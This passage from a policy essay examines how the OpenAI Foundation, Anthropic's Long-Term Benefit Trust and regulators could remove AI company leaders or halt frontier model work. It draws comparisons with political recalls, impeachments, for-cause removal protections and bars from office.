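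The case therefore shows that a foundation can remove leaders when doing so serves profit. It gives little evidence about whether a foundation can remove them when investors would lose money, which the guardians of an AI company may have to attempt. After the removal, Sørensen chaired both the foundation and the company, so the foundation no longer had an independent chair to judge the company's new leadership.

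### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. After the change, the Foundation owned about 26 percent of OpenAI Group, a stake worth around $130 billion, and Microsoft owned about 27 percent.

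The Foundation holds special shares, called Class N, that let it appoint and remove the company's directors, so its control does not depend on that 26 percent. Investors cannot cancel this right by voting. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they generally carry no votes.)

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the reorganisation after OpenAI accepted several terms. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The Foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to a model or stop its release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board.

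The overlap between the two boards weakens all of this. After Larry Summers left both in November 2025, the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them made up the entire board of the company it was meant to supervise. The eighth, Kolter, served only on the Foundation's board. The terms required a second such director within a year.

Adding one director from outside the company to the Foundation's board could decide whether Altman can be dismissed. Suppose three of the company's seven directors want to dismiss him and the other four, including Altman, don't. The three lose the vote, but they can take the matter to the Foundation. Kolter's support there would give them four votes out of eight, one short of a majority. If a ninth director from outside the company also agreed with them, they would have five votes out of nine and could use the Foundation's power to replace the company's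 board.

If dismissing a popular chief executive cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, the Foundation would lose about $26 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work. The prospect of that loss gives the Foundation some of the caution that Ben & Jerry's directors lacked, but also a reason not to act when it should.

OpenAI's structure is hard to abandon because the two attorneys general could block a change. That protection depends on officials who can change their minds or lose elections. Fortune (2026) reported a concern that if the structure lowers the price OpenAI can get in a public offering, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 terms.

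### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and announced on 20 November that the sale had closed (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes a structure that divides control between the Trust and the founders.

| Share class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
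| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, which elect the other directors |
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | The other 49.9% of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |

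The Class T and Class F votes can't be added together, because they decide different things. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders can normally choose the other three. The founders can also decide any other question put to shareholders generally. According to Zinner, one of the Trust's four seats requires an additional approval, so the Trust may be free to fill only three of the seven.

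The Trust first held a majority of the board in April 2026, when it filled a fourth of the seven seats by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It lost that majority in May, when another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), reports that his seat was still empty in early October, so the Trust had chosen only three of the six people on the board. The right to appoint a majority gives the trustees much less power if they leave a seat empty for five months.

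If most of the founders can't agree how to vote the founders' share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, as Lichtenberg explains, so the public shareholders and employees effectively decide. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, which would slow any attempt by other shareholders to replace directors.

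The Trust has less direct power than some accounts suggest. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, calls the Trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The charter required Anthropic to warn the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. A trustee who wanted to stop such a step would presumably have to persuade the directors to block it.

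### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic's Trust originally had a "failsafe" that let a supermajority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The required supermajority increased over time, on the reasoning that firmer commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful. The trustees could also agree to changes with the stockholders or, for a time, with the directors.

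Fried and Reiter describe this override and note that its full details were never public. According to Longterm Wiki, a weak source because it is machine-written, the threshold under an earlier charter was 85 percent of the voting power from November 2025, with a separate route that depended on the founders' shares. By September 2026 the charter had no way for shareholders to overrule the Trust, according to loops, who concluded that the mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

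The listing seems to have moved the power to override the Trust from investors to insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees agree. That would fit with the employees' Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters. The founders' share of the general vote also fits, since everyone else together has 49.9 percent and any override that needs a majority of that vote now needs the founders.

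The share of employees required to win the vote is the number to look for in the current charter and trust agreement. If a simple majority is enough, a chief executive whom the staff like could survive almost any decision by the Trust, but if it takes 85 percent, a minority of worried researchers could protect the trustees. It matters just as much whether the vote can take place within days of a dismissal, while people are still angry, or only after a notice period.

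Investors who bought shares in November have no realistic way to use the override themselves. The founders and employees own a lot of stock, though, and would often want the same thing as the investors. Lichtenberg estimates that each co-founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. But the founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their holdings, and their interest in the share price may shrink as they give them away.

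### Removing a chief executive, vote by vote

At both companies, the directors can dismiss the chief executive at an ordinary board meeting. The guardians come in only if the directors refuse.

| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The company's board votes | Four of seven directors, on the late 2025 membership | Four of seven directors if every seat is full |
| If the board refuses, the guardians replace directors | A majority of the Foundation's board, most of whom are also the company's directors | The trustees, who can replace four directors but not the other three |
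| The new board votes | A majority | A majority, which the Trust's four directors have if they agree |
| Who could reverse it by voting | The company's directors, or the Foundation by replacing them | The company's directors, the trustees by replacing four of them, or the founders and employees by overruling the Trust |
| Who could force a reversal without a vote | Staff, Microsoft and other investors | Staff, founders and suppliers of computing power |

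Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, are both directors, and the Trust chose neither of them. If the Trust's four directors voted to dismiss him as chief executive and the other three voted against, he would lose the job. But the Trust couldn't remove him from the board, because his seat depends on the general vote, which the founders control. He would stay on as a director, much as Travis Kalanick did at Uber, and would help decide how to vote the founders' share.

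An empty seat leaves three directors on each side, so the vote is tied. Under the charter that loops describes, the chief executive normally breaks ties, but not where he has a conflict of interest, as he surely would over his own dismissal, so the motion would fail. If he stayed away, it could pass by three to two. If he attended and abstained, three votes out of six directors present would not be a majority under Delaware's usual rule. The trustees would do better to fill the seat first, but that would warn everyone that something was about to happen.

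Once the four directors had acted, the founders could ask the employees to join them in overruling the Trust. The outcome would then depend on the employees, as it did on OpenAI's staff in 2023, but Anthropic's employees would have a legal vote as well as the threat to resign. The founders would find it harder to threaten to leave, because if leaving Anthropic also meant leaving the company that holds their share, a walkout by five of the seven would end the founders' majority after 90 days.

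Investors could probably do less damage to Anthropic than they could have done to OpenAI. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its offering and a private sale of shares, while about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. With that much cash, it could wait for investors to calm down. Its suppliers may have more leverage because they have contractual rights over financing, delivery and unpaid rent, although nobody has shown that any supplier has used these rights to influence who runs Anthropic.

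OpenAI's Foundation has a simpler path on paper, because it can replace the whole board and no investor or employee vote can overrule it. To reverse its decision, opponents would have to persuade the Foundation's own directors or make it too damaging for them to continue, which is how Altman's supporters won in 2023. Almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be judging a colleague.

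### Whether an override makes guardians too weak

Anthropic's Trust has never had to act against the founders, so nobody knows if it would. Trustees who depend on the company for information and have no role in strategy may not recognise a reason to act. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They have run large institutions and advised governments, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety.

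The founders also have some part in the process of choosing the people who could remove them. The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before making new appointments, and Anthropic has used an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to KSL. The notice gives a founder time to object in private before the trustees commit themselves, though it doesn't give her a veto.

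The override is the most serious problem on this side of the argument. It originally let investors protect themselves from trustees who destroyed the company's value. If Mowshowitz is right, it now belongs partly to the chief executive whom the trustees might want to remove. He would need most founders and the employees to agree, but he would still have a say in whether to overrule his own removal. Vonk (2026) adds in *Anthropic goes public* that governments are the only outsiders left to check the founders and trustees, because the structure deliberately switches off oversight by shareholders.

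The defence of an override is that companies may not create guardians without one. Fried and Reiter expect few to do so after what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Investors who fear losing everything will refuse to buy or insist on a lower price. An override limits that loss, so a company can give its guardians real powers and still raise money. Anthropic's lawyers could also call its override a way to correct mistakes, since in 2023 the company regarded the Trust as a modest experiment.

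Anthropic's offering is some evidence against that argument. Suppose investors thought there was one chance in 20 that the trustees would wipe out the company, and that nobody could stop them. They should then pay about 5 percent less for the shares, or roughly $4 billion less on an offering of $81 billion. That is a large sum, but a company of this size could bear it. Buyers in November could not use the override themselves, but the shares still sold for $83, above the range of $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first proposed. The price doesn't prove that buyers were unconcerned about the trustees, since they may have trusted the founders to restrain them. But it suggests that outside investors do not always need an override of their own.

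A better argument for an override comes from OpenAI in 2023. Nobody had a legal way to overrule the directors, so staff and investors threatened a mass walkout, and the matter was over in five days. A formal vote with a known threshold and a waiting period might have slowed them down. It would also have given the directors time to publish their reasons and hesitant employees an alternative to signing a letter. This only helps if people vote instead of walking out, since otherwise the guardians face both threats.

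The details of the override clause probably matter more than whether it exists. A drafter can delay the vote by 90 days, so that the successor has time to settle in before an override can undo the dismissal. The drafter can also limit the vote to the Trust's future powers, leaving in place any removal the trustees have already made. The removed person should have no vote, and neither should a holding company in which that person takes part. At Anthropic this last rule would exclude the founders' share from a vote over its chief executive and leave the decision to the employees and the Class A shareholders. Founders would object that the rule takes away the protection they had asked for, but it would also be the first real test of whether the Trust can act against them.

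## Protecting those who vote for removal and preventing a return

Limits on an override protect a dismissal once the trustees have voted for it, but they don't protect the trustees. A leader who survives a removal attempt, or returns after one, can punish the people who took part. Many people who expect this won't take part.

### What signing a petition cost Venezuelans

Venezuela's 1999 constitution lets voters force a recall vote on an elected official halfway through the term if 20 percent of the electorate signs a petition. Opponents of President Hugo Chávez ran three petition drives between late 2002 and December 2003. The Supreme Court and the electoral council blocked the first two. For the third, almost 3.5 million people signed at official stations over four days. The council questioned 1.2 million signatures, and more than half of those signers came back to confirm theirs. Chávez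 won the recall vote in August 2004 with 59 percent.

That vote was secret, but the petitions were not. A pro-government legislator, Luis Tascón, posted the signers' names on his website, and a billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." Names from the third petition also went into a computer program called Maisanta. Anyone who typed in an identity card number could see whether its holder had signed. After Chávez won, copies of the program spread through the public sector.

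The economists Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, estimated that the signers' earnings then fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. In their longer working paper (2009), they matched the lists to 145,937 people in a national household survey, using birth date, gender and neighbourhood, and compared signers with non-signers from 1997 to 2006. Before the petitions, signers earned about 9.5 percent more than non-signers. That lead hardly changed until 2004 and then shrank abruptly in 2005, when the signers' employment rate also fell relative to that of non-signers. Because the lead didn't shrink earlier, the losses can't be explained by signers already doing worse under Chávez. A general slump in their jobs can't explain them either, because non-signers with similar schooling or in similar occupations had no comparable loss.

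People who had signed the third petition saw their earnings drop by about 9 percent. Those who had signed only the earlier ones had no measurable loss, although their names had been online too. This suggests that the searchable program caused the losses, and that publishing the names alone did much less harm. But people who signed the third petition may also have been more active opponents, whom an employer could recognise without a list. The data show who lost income but not who ordered it, and they end in 2006.

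The working paper also has a simple model of the decision to sign. In it, no single signature changes the outcome, so people sign for the satisfaction of opposing the president, *T*. They sign only if *T* exceeds π*P*, where *P* is the punishment and π is the chance that the president survives. If the punishment would cost someone $1,000 and the president has a 60 percent chance of surviving, that person signs only if opposing the president is worth more than $600 to them. Threats therefore work best for a leader who looks likely to survive.

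### What happened to ten House Republicans

Members of the US Congress need their party's voters to keep their seats, even though no government office can fire them. Ten House Republicans voted to impeach Trump in January 2021. Four of them retired, and four lost primaries in 2022 to challengers Trump had endorsed: Liz Cheney, Peter Meijer, Tom Rice and Jaime Herrera Beutler. Only Dan Newhouse and David Valadao were still in the House after the 2024 election, according to NBC News' *Two Republicans who voted to impeach Trump after Jan. 6*.

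Two of the six who ran in 2022 kept their seats, whereas more than 90 percent of House members who seek re-election usually win. Only four other House Republicans lost primaries that year, two of them to colleagues after states merged their districts. The retirements are weaker evidence of retaliation, because at least two of the four would also have had to run against a Republican colleague in a merged district.

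Newhouse and Valadao both represent states where candidates of all parties compete in one primary and the top two advance to the general election. The Hill's *Last 2 pro-impeachment House Republicans survive reelection* reports that Newhouse came second in the 2024 primary to Jerrod Sessler, whom Trump had endorsed, and then beat him in the general election. In a primary for Republicans only, Newhouse would almost certainly have lost his seat. But Herrera Beutler, who like Newhouse represented Washington state, lost her seat under the same rules.

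Newhouse told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that he would not run again. Valadao lost to a Democrat in November 2026 (CBS News, *House Republican David Valadao, who voted for Trump's impeachment, loses reelection* (2026)). Impeachment probably had little to do with his defeat, since Democrats won more than 250 seats in that election (Bullis and Green, *Republicans reel from staggering losses in return to Capitol Hill* (2026)) and he had also lost in 2018, another bad year for Republicans. From January 2027, none of the ten Republicans who voted for impeachment will be in the House.

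Mitt Romney, who voted twice to convict Trump, told his biographer McKay Coppins that he was paying $5,000 a day for his family's security. That is about $1.8 million a year, which few legislators could afford.

### Secret and open ballots

Three weeks after Cheney voted to impeach Trump, House Republicans voted 145 to 61 by secret ballot to keep her in her party leadership post. In May 2021, after she had continued to criticise Trump, they removed her by a voice vote, with no record of the count or of who voted which way. Some of the 145 may have thought she was wrong about impeachment but entitled to her opinion. Still, many of them were evidently willing to defend her when Trump couldn't see how they voted, though only nine had joined her in the public vote to impeach him.

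Jeff Flake, a former Republican senator, guessed in 2019 that at least 35 Republican senators would vote to remove Trump in a secret ballot. Nobody could test his guess, because twenty senators are enough to force a recorded vote under the US Constitution, which lets a fifth of the members present demand one.

A secret ballot weakens threats and bribes because the person behind them can't tell whether the member obeyed. It fails when the result or the circumstances reveal how people voted, as when Yoon's party walked out and anyone who stayed was visibly defying it. It also does little to protect members of a small board. When four of OpenAI's six directors removed the other two from their posts, it was clear who had voted for removal.

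A secret ballot also prevents voters from checking how their representatives voted. In August 2013 Brazil's Chamber of Deputies voted by secret ballot on whether to expel Natan Donadon, a deputy who was already in prison for embezzlement. Expulsion needed 257 votes and got 233. After a public outcry, Congress abolished secret ballots for expelling its members. In February 2014 the chamber voted again, openly, and expelled him by 467 votes to none. The evidence against him had barely changed, but his colleagues could no longer protect him without their voters finding out.

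Secret voting helps when the people voting privately want the leader gone and fear reprisals, but it does harm when they want to keep a leader whom the public has good reason to remove. Whoever drafts the removal rules has to judge which is more likely, and for elected legislators the answer may change from case to case.

The US House uses both secret and recorded votes. On 10 November 2026, House Republicans elected Jim Jordan as their leader by 106 votes to 73 in a secret ballot. The same day, the House voted 211 to 204 to send an impeachment of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to committee (Inquisitr's *Jim Jordan defeats Steve Scalise 106-73 for House GOP leadership* (2026)). Voters can look up how their representative voted on Hegseth, but not on Jordan.

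### Dismissal only for cause

Officials who investigate or judge a leader also need protection from dismissal. The usual method is a for-cause rule, which lets a superior dismiss an official only for specified failings, such as neglect of duty, and not over a disagreement. A dismissed official can challenge the decision in court.

US inspectors general, who look for fraud and abuse inside federal agencies, have weaker protection. The president may dismiss them for almost any reason but must give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive explanation. On 24 January 2025 Trump fired 17 of them with identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities", and eight sued, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*.

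In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors general he had fired. To get their jobs back at that stage, they had to show irreparable harm, and missing 30 days of work did not qualify (Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025)). She also noted that Trump could fire them again after giving proper notice, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Congress had set no penalty for ignoring the notice procedure. A clause stating that a dismissal has no effect until the notice period ends would have kept them at work for at least those 30 days, giving Congress time to object.

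#### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and Congress had allowed the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Both sued, but Bedoya later left the case to look for other work, according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*.

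A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended the order and then ruled against her on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. The majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to the voters, so the officials who use that power must answer to the president. He added that officials independent of the president often end up serving Congress instead.

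The three dissenting justices pointed out that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. They also thought the early history of the removal power was much less clear than Roberts claimed.

The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* treated writing binding rules, deciding cases against private parties and suing on behalf of the United States all as executive power. The president can therefore probably now fire members of dozens of federal commissions without cause (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the central bank's distinct history. The administration had not let Lisa Cook, the governor in that case, argue her case before it fired her (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but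 not Fed director*, 2026).

Members of a new federal body that could issue binding orders to companies would almost certainly lack for-cause protection, so the president could fire them for ruling against a favored company leader. Members of a body that only investigated and reported to Congress might still be protected, because the Court contrasted investigating with the power to sue, but it did not decide this question. The ruling interprets the federal Constitution's rules for the president, so it does not stop states from protecting their own officials.

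The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a minimum number of members before a commission acts, demand a supermajority so that one party can't act alone, withhold consent to the president's nominees, or take powers back. Most of these make it harder for a commission to act. That would help if the fear was a president using the commission against opponents, but not if the commission's job was to stop someone. When Trump fired one member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board no longer had enough members to decide cases.

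### Barring a removed leader from office

In many countries, a removed leader can compete to fill the vacancy. *Democracy's Other Boundary Problem*, by Ginsburg, Huq and Landau, compares the rules that prevent this.

| Country | When a bar applies | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | After conviction, by a separate vote | The Senate, in practice by a simple majority | Permanent |
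| Brazil | After conviction; the Senate held a separate vote in 2016 | The Senate, by two-thirds | 8 years |
| Chile | Automatically on conviction | The Senate | 5 years |
| Paraguay | Never, because impeachment only removes | Nobody | None |
| Colombia | After a disciplinary finding | The procurator general, with a court's approval since 2023 | Varies |

The US Senate has convicted eight officials, all of them judges, and barred three from future office. It did not vote on barring Alcee Hastings, a judge it removed in 1989 over bribery allegations. Hastings won a seat in the House in 1992 and kept it until his death in 2021.

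In Trump's second trial, the House asked the Senate to convict him and bar him from future office. A bar takes only a simple majority, and 57 senators voted to convict. But by the Senate's practice the vote on a bar follows a conviction, so it was never held after Trump was acquitted. The Fourteenth Amendment also excludes from office officials who broke their oath by engaging in insurrection. Colorado's highest court ordered Trump off the state's ballot on that basis in December 2023. The Supreme Court reversed the order in March 2024, ruling that states can't enforce the clause against candidates for federal office, and Trump won the presidency in November.

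Brazil's Senate removed Rousseff with 61 votes and then immediately held a separate vote on barring her from office. Only 42 senators supported the bar, which needed 54. She ran for the Senate in 2018 and lost. Ginsburg and his co-authors suggest that a single combined vote might have changed either result. Separate votes probably make removal easier, because a hesitant ally can vote to remove a leader without ending the leader's career, but they also make a return more likely.

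Legislators can be tempted to add a ban on returning to office after they have removed a leader. Lithuania's parliament removed President Rolando Paksas in 2004, and when he tried to run again, it passed a law to stop him. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that his permanent exclusion from parliament was disproportionate.

### The case against bars

Barring a leader from office takes a choice away from voters, and the people who impose the ban may be the leader's rivals. Cambodia's courts dissolved the main opposition party in 2017 and banned its leaders from politics for five years, and the ruling party then won all 125 seats in the 2018 election. Russia kept Alexei Navalny out of its presidential election with a fraud conviction that was widely seen as a sham. Critics of such bans argue that if a leader is dangerous, opponents should be able to persuade voters of it.

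Ginsburg, Huq and Landau reply that voters may not get a second chance if the leader they elect rigs later elections. They also note that nearly every presidential democracy already has term limits, which bar good leaders too. They would restrict bars to people who threaten democracy itself, define the disqualifying conduct precisely, make most bars temporary, and leave the decision to courts or agencies. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy also defends bars that courts can review, but concedes that a ban on insurrectionists would catch some whose cause was just.

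Who holds the power to bar people from office affects how often it is used. Legislators rarely bar one another, which Ginsburg and his co-authors attribute to fear that the other side will retaliate. Courts and agencies have less reason to fear retaliation. In the year to June 2020, Colombia's procurator general disciplined 266 mayors, councillors and governors, and barred about a third of them from office.

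#### When a bar creates a martyr

In 2013 the same Colombian office removed Gustavo Petro as mayor of Bogotá and barred him for 15 years over how he had reorganised rubbish collection. Thousands of people protested in the city's main square. A court later annulled the penalty, and Petro won the presidency in 2022. Turkey's Constitutional Court banned the Islamist Welfare Party in 1998. Its former members founded a new party, which has governed since 2002 under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whom the courts had also jailed and barred. Brazilian judges kept Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva out of the 2018 presidential race but annulled his convictions in 2021, and he won in 2022. Imran Khan's candidates won more seats than any other party's while he was in prison and unable to stand.

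All of these politicians still had large followings when the authorities acted, and many people outside their own parties thought the offence minor or doubtful. A bar seems most likely to backfire in those conditions. Yet a bar matters mainly for leaders who are still popular, because an unpopular leader wouldn't win another election anyway. A popular leader can also get around a bar by having someone else run. In Thailand, Thaksin Shinawatra's sister won the 2011 election while he was in exile.

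These cases are famous because the politicians came back. Few people outside Colombia remember the barred mayors whose careers ended quietly, so the well-known cases probably make bars on holding office look less effective than they are.

### Choices for the drafter

The people who start a removal need secrecy most, because they act before anyone knows whether it will succeed. In Britain, Conservative MPs send confidential letters to a senior backbencher, who announces only that enough have arrived to trigger a vote. The signers of Venezuela's recall petition would have needed similar protection, with their names held by someone other than a pro-government electoral council. The final vote can then be open if the voters are elected officials. If a company's employees can vote to overrule its trustees, that ballot should be secret, since some OpenAI staff said they had felt pressure to sign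 the 2023 letter.

A single long term protects deciders better than renewable short ones, because nobody can punish them by declining to reappoint them. Dismissal should require a stated cause and a hearing, and the decider should stay in office until a court has ruled. These protections also make a bad decider harder to remove, so the permitted causes should include persistent failure to do the job, such as missing most meetings.

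**Pay and legal costs.** Bedoya's withdrawal shows that a legal right is less useful to someone who can't afford to wait for the judgment. A trust could promise to pay a dismissed trustee until the end of the term unless a court finds good cause for the dismissal. The pay must not depend on how trustees vote. Paying five trustees $500,000 a year for five years would cost $12.5 million, a small amount for a company that raises billions. Delaware companies can also promise to cover directors' legal costs as they arise, and a later board normally can't cancel that promise for things the directors have already done. Money for lawyers and security is safer with an outside trustee, because a leader who returns will control the company's accounts.

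**Length of the bar.** For a president, the bar on returning to office should cover at least the election that fills the vacancy and the term that follows. Otherwise, the leader can turn that election into a vote on the removal. Brazil's eight-year bar is more than long enough. A permanent bar gives supporters a stronger grievance and the leader less reason to leave peacefully.

A company can do something similar by barring a dismissed chief executive from returning for a year. Altman and Huang were both back within two weeks, while their supporters were still mobilised. The rule has to be in the charter, which directors can't change without shareholder approval, because a board under pressure would repeal its own rule. The bar would also stop a board from quickly reversing a mistaken dismissal, so the charter could allow an earlier return if an outside investigation clears the leader.

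## Who can order a frontier AI project to stop

As of December 2026, a company's own managers can stop the training, release or internal use of its models. Removing the chief executive doesn't stop that work. The European Commission and the US Commerce Department can restrict a model that is already on the market, but neither EU nor US law expressly gives any official the power to halt a training run.

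| Who | What they can stop | On what trigger | Cost of refusing | Known uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate | Training, internal use, release | Dangerous capabilities or a security alert | None outside the company | July and August 2026 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Release | Its own judgement of the risk | Possible action by state attorneys general | None |
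| Anthropic's management | Training, internal use, release | Its own judgement | None outside the company | No training pause made public |
| Google DeepMind's management | Training, internal use, release | An inadequate safety case, or its own judgement | None outside the company | No training pause made public |
| European Commission | A model's availability in the EU | A breach of the AI Act or a serious systemic risk | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
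| US Commerce Department | Access by foreign nationals, on a disputed reading of export law | A national security risk | Civil fines, and prison for wilful violations | June 2026 |
| US National Security Agency | Nothing by any published order, but it makes requests | Its own judgement | Unknown | Autumn 2026 |
| Officials in California, New York and Illinois | Nothing directly | None | Fines for failing to publish or report | None |
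| White House, under the September 2026 accord | Nothing | None | None, because the accord is voluntary | None |

The last column covers only what companies have disclosed or reporters have uncovered.

### What the companies have promised

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework*, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promised not to release a High model until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also required safeguards during development, even if it did not plan to release the model, and promised to halt further development until it had decided what those safeguards should be.

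At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The board can reverse that decision. Changes to the company's safety framework follow the same route, so the person a pause would constrain can also approve looser rules. The 2025 revision loosened the rules. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

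The check outside OpenAI's management is the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. That power doesn't extend to training, and the committee isn't known to have used it.

In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI presented these steps as a decision to slow down rather than a requirement of its safety framework. It was also rewriting that framework, most of which dated from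 2023 (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

One can read this as a threshold working as intended, since OpenAI gave up research time to harden its systems during the pause. One can also read it as a company reaching the threshold at which it had promised to halt, briefly pausing part of its training, and then changing the threshold. It is hard to choose between the two readings because no outsider had to agree that the new safeguards were good enough.

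*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level before the required protections were ready. Anthropic (2026) dropped this commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. TIME also described a narrower promise in the new version, to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

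In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, according to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of its directors, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The reviews give the Trust more information, but it still can't order a pause. The policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July, its fifth version in under five months. Under the procedure Anthropic set out in 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

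Anthropic's reasons deserve some weight. If one careful company stops and its rivals don't, the less careful companies set the pace, and a promise that everyone expects a company to break protects nobody. But a fixed threshold helps people without formal power. A researcher who thought a model had crossed the old threshold could have pointed to it, and colleagues and trustees would have known what was supposed to happen next. Under the new policy, that researcher has to persuade managers that a pause is wise. It isn't clear who inside the company would make the final decision. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic's managers defer to the board over releasing a dangerous model.

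Google DeepMind hedged its promise to pause from the start. In 2024 it said that if a model approached a dangerous capability level before protections were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions such as more precise tests. Its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework relies more on review. An internal governance body must approve a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, before a model's general release and before large-scale internal use of any model that could greatly speed up AI research. Google has said it may not follow its framework if other developers don't adopt similar rules.

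Outside assessors now work inside two of these companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies announced what the assessors may examine and publish, but neither gave them a vote on training or release. An assessor who finds something alarming can warn the managers and then tell the public. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

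### What the law can stop

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a stop order written for frontier AI. It allows the European Commission to ask a company to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties it enforces took effect. The Commission will probably start with a "structured dialogue". If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding.

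Under the article, the Commission requests the measure, but it can fine a company that ignores the request up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Suppose a company has €50 billion in turnover, a fifth of it from Europe. Withdrawing its main model from Europe for six months could cost up to €5 billion in sales, while the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, so paying the fine once would be cheaper. But the company could still expect further fines and a long fight with a regulator that has other powers over it, so few companies would openly refuse.

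The larger gap is that the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The Commission could therefore have a dangerous model recalled after its release, but it probably couldn't stop the company from training it or experimenting with it beforehand.

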